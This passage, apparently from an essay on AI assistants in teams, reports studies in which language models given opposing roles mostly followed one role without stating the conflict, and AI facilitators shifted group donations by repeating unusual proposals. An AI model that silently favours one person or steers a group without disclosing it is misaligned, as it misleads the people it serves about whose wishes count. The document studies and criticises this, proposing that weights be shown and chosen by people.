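The recommendation matters more because people cannot easily see when an assistant favours someone. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-size language models pairs of opposing roles, such as buyer and seller, with equal authority and no rule for settling conflicts. The models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of responses when asked directly whether both roles could be satisfied, but stated it in only 22% of responses when carrying out ordinary tasks. In 45% of the task responses, they simply followed one role.

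About 35% of the compromises still leaned toward one role, and in the buyer–seller pair, 62% leaned toward the buyer. If Ana and Ben's assistant announces a "mixed set", they should check what is in it, since it might have five of her features and one of his. Lee and colleagues used a second language model to judge the answers and took the roles from a prompt instead of from real people, so the percentages may be quite different for a current assistant in a real team.

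Parisi and colleagues found something similar with real people and real money. Groups with one AI facilitator gave 5.5 percentage points less to the Global Fund for Women than groups with no facilitator, and groups with a different AI facilitator gave 3.8 points less. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators made unusual proposals seem more legitimate by repeating them. These comparisons were exploratory, so another experiment is needed to confirm them. Participants still preferred to have a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, but the facilitators didn't make participation more equal. A team's satisfaction with its assistant is therefore poor evidence that the assistant treats everyone alike.

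The assistant could instead show everyone the weights it uses, announce any change before it takes effect, and ask for consent. Córdova and colleagues' experiment indirectly supports doing this in the shared conversation. Group and private messages led to equally accurate decisions, but participants rated the group messages higher on seven of eight measures. Some who received private messages disliked that everyone got different ones. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark protocol, by contrast, each user's update covers only their own requests and authorized changes to the shared information. This protects secrets, but Ben's update would not show him that Ana's wishes had started to count for more.

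*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), a study of what workers value in their colleagues, suggests that team tools should show competing assumptions and evidence and shouldn't present agreement as settled too early. The study did not test this proposal. Its respondents gave conflict management and consensus building low priority, so a team may not ask for such features even if it needs them.

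Disclosure also doesn't settle who is responsible for the decision. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), several students wanted an AI mediator to give advice when their team had a disagreement to resolve. One participant objected that an AI can't take responsibility for what it says and so shouldn't count as a team member. On that view, the assistant may calculate the results of each set of weights, but Ana, Ben or their manager has to choose the weights.

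No study cited here tests whether people notice when an assistant gives more weight to those who have forecast well, or whether showing them the weights would help. A team could test this with two versions of the assistant, one that keeps the weights fixed and one that shifts them, and ask members after a few releases whose wishes had counted more.
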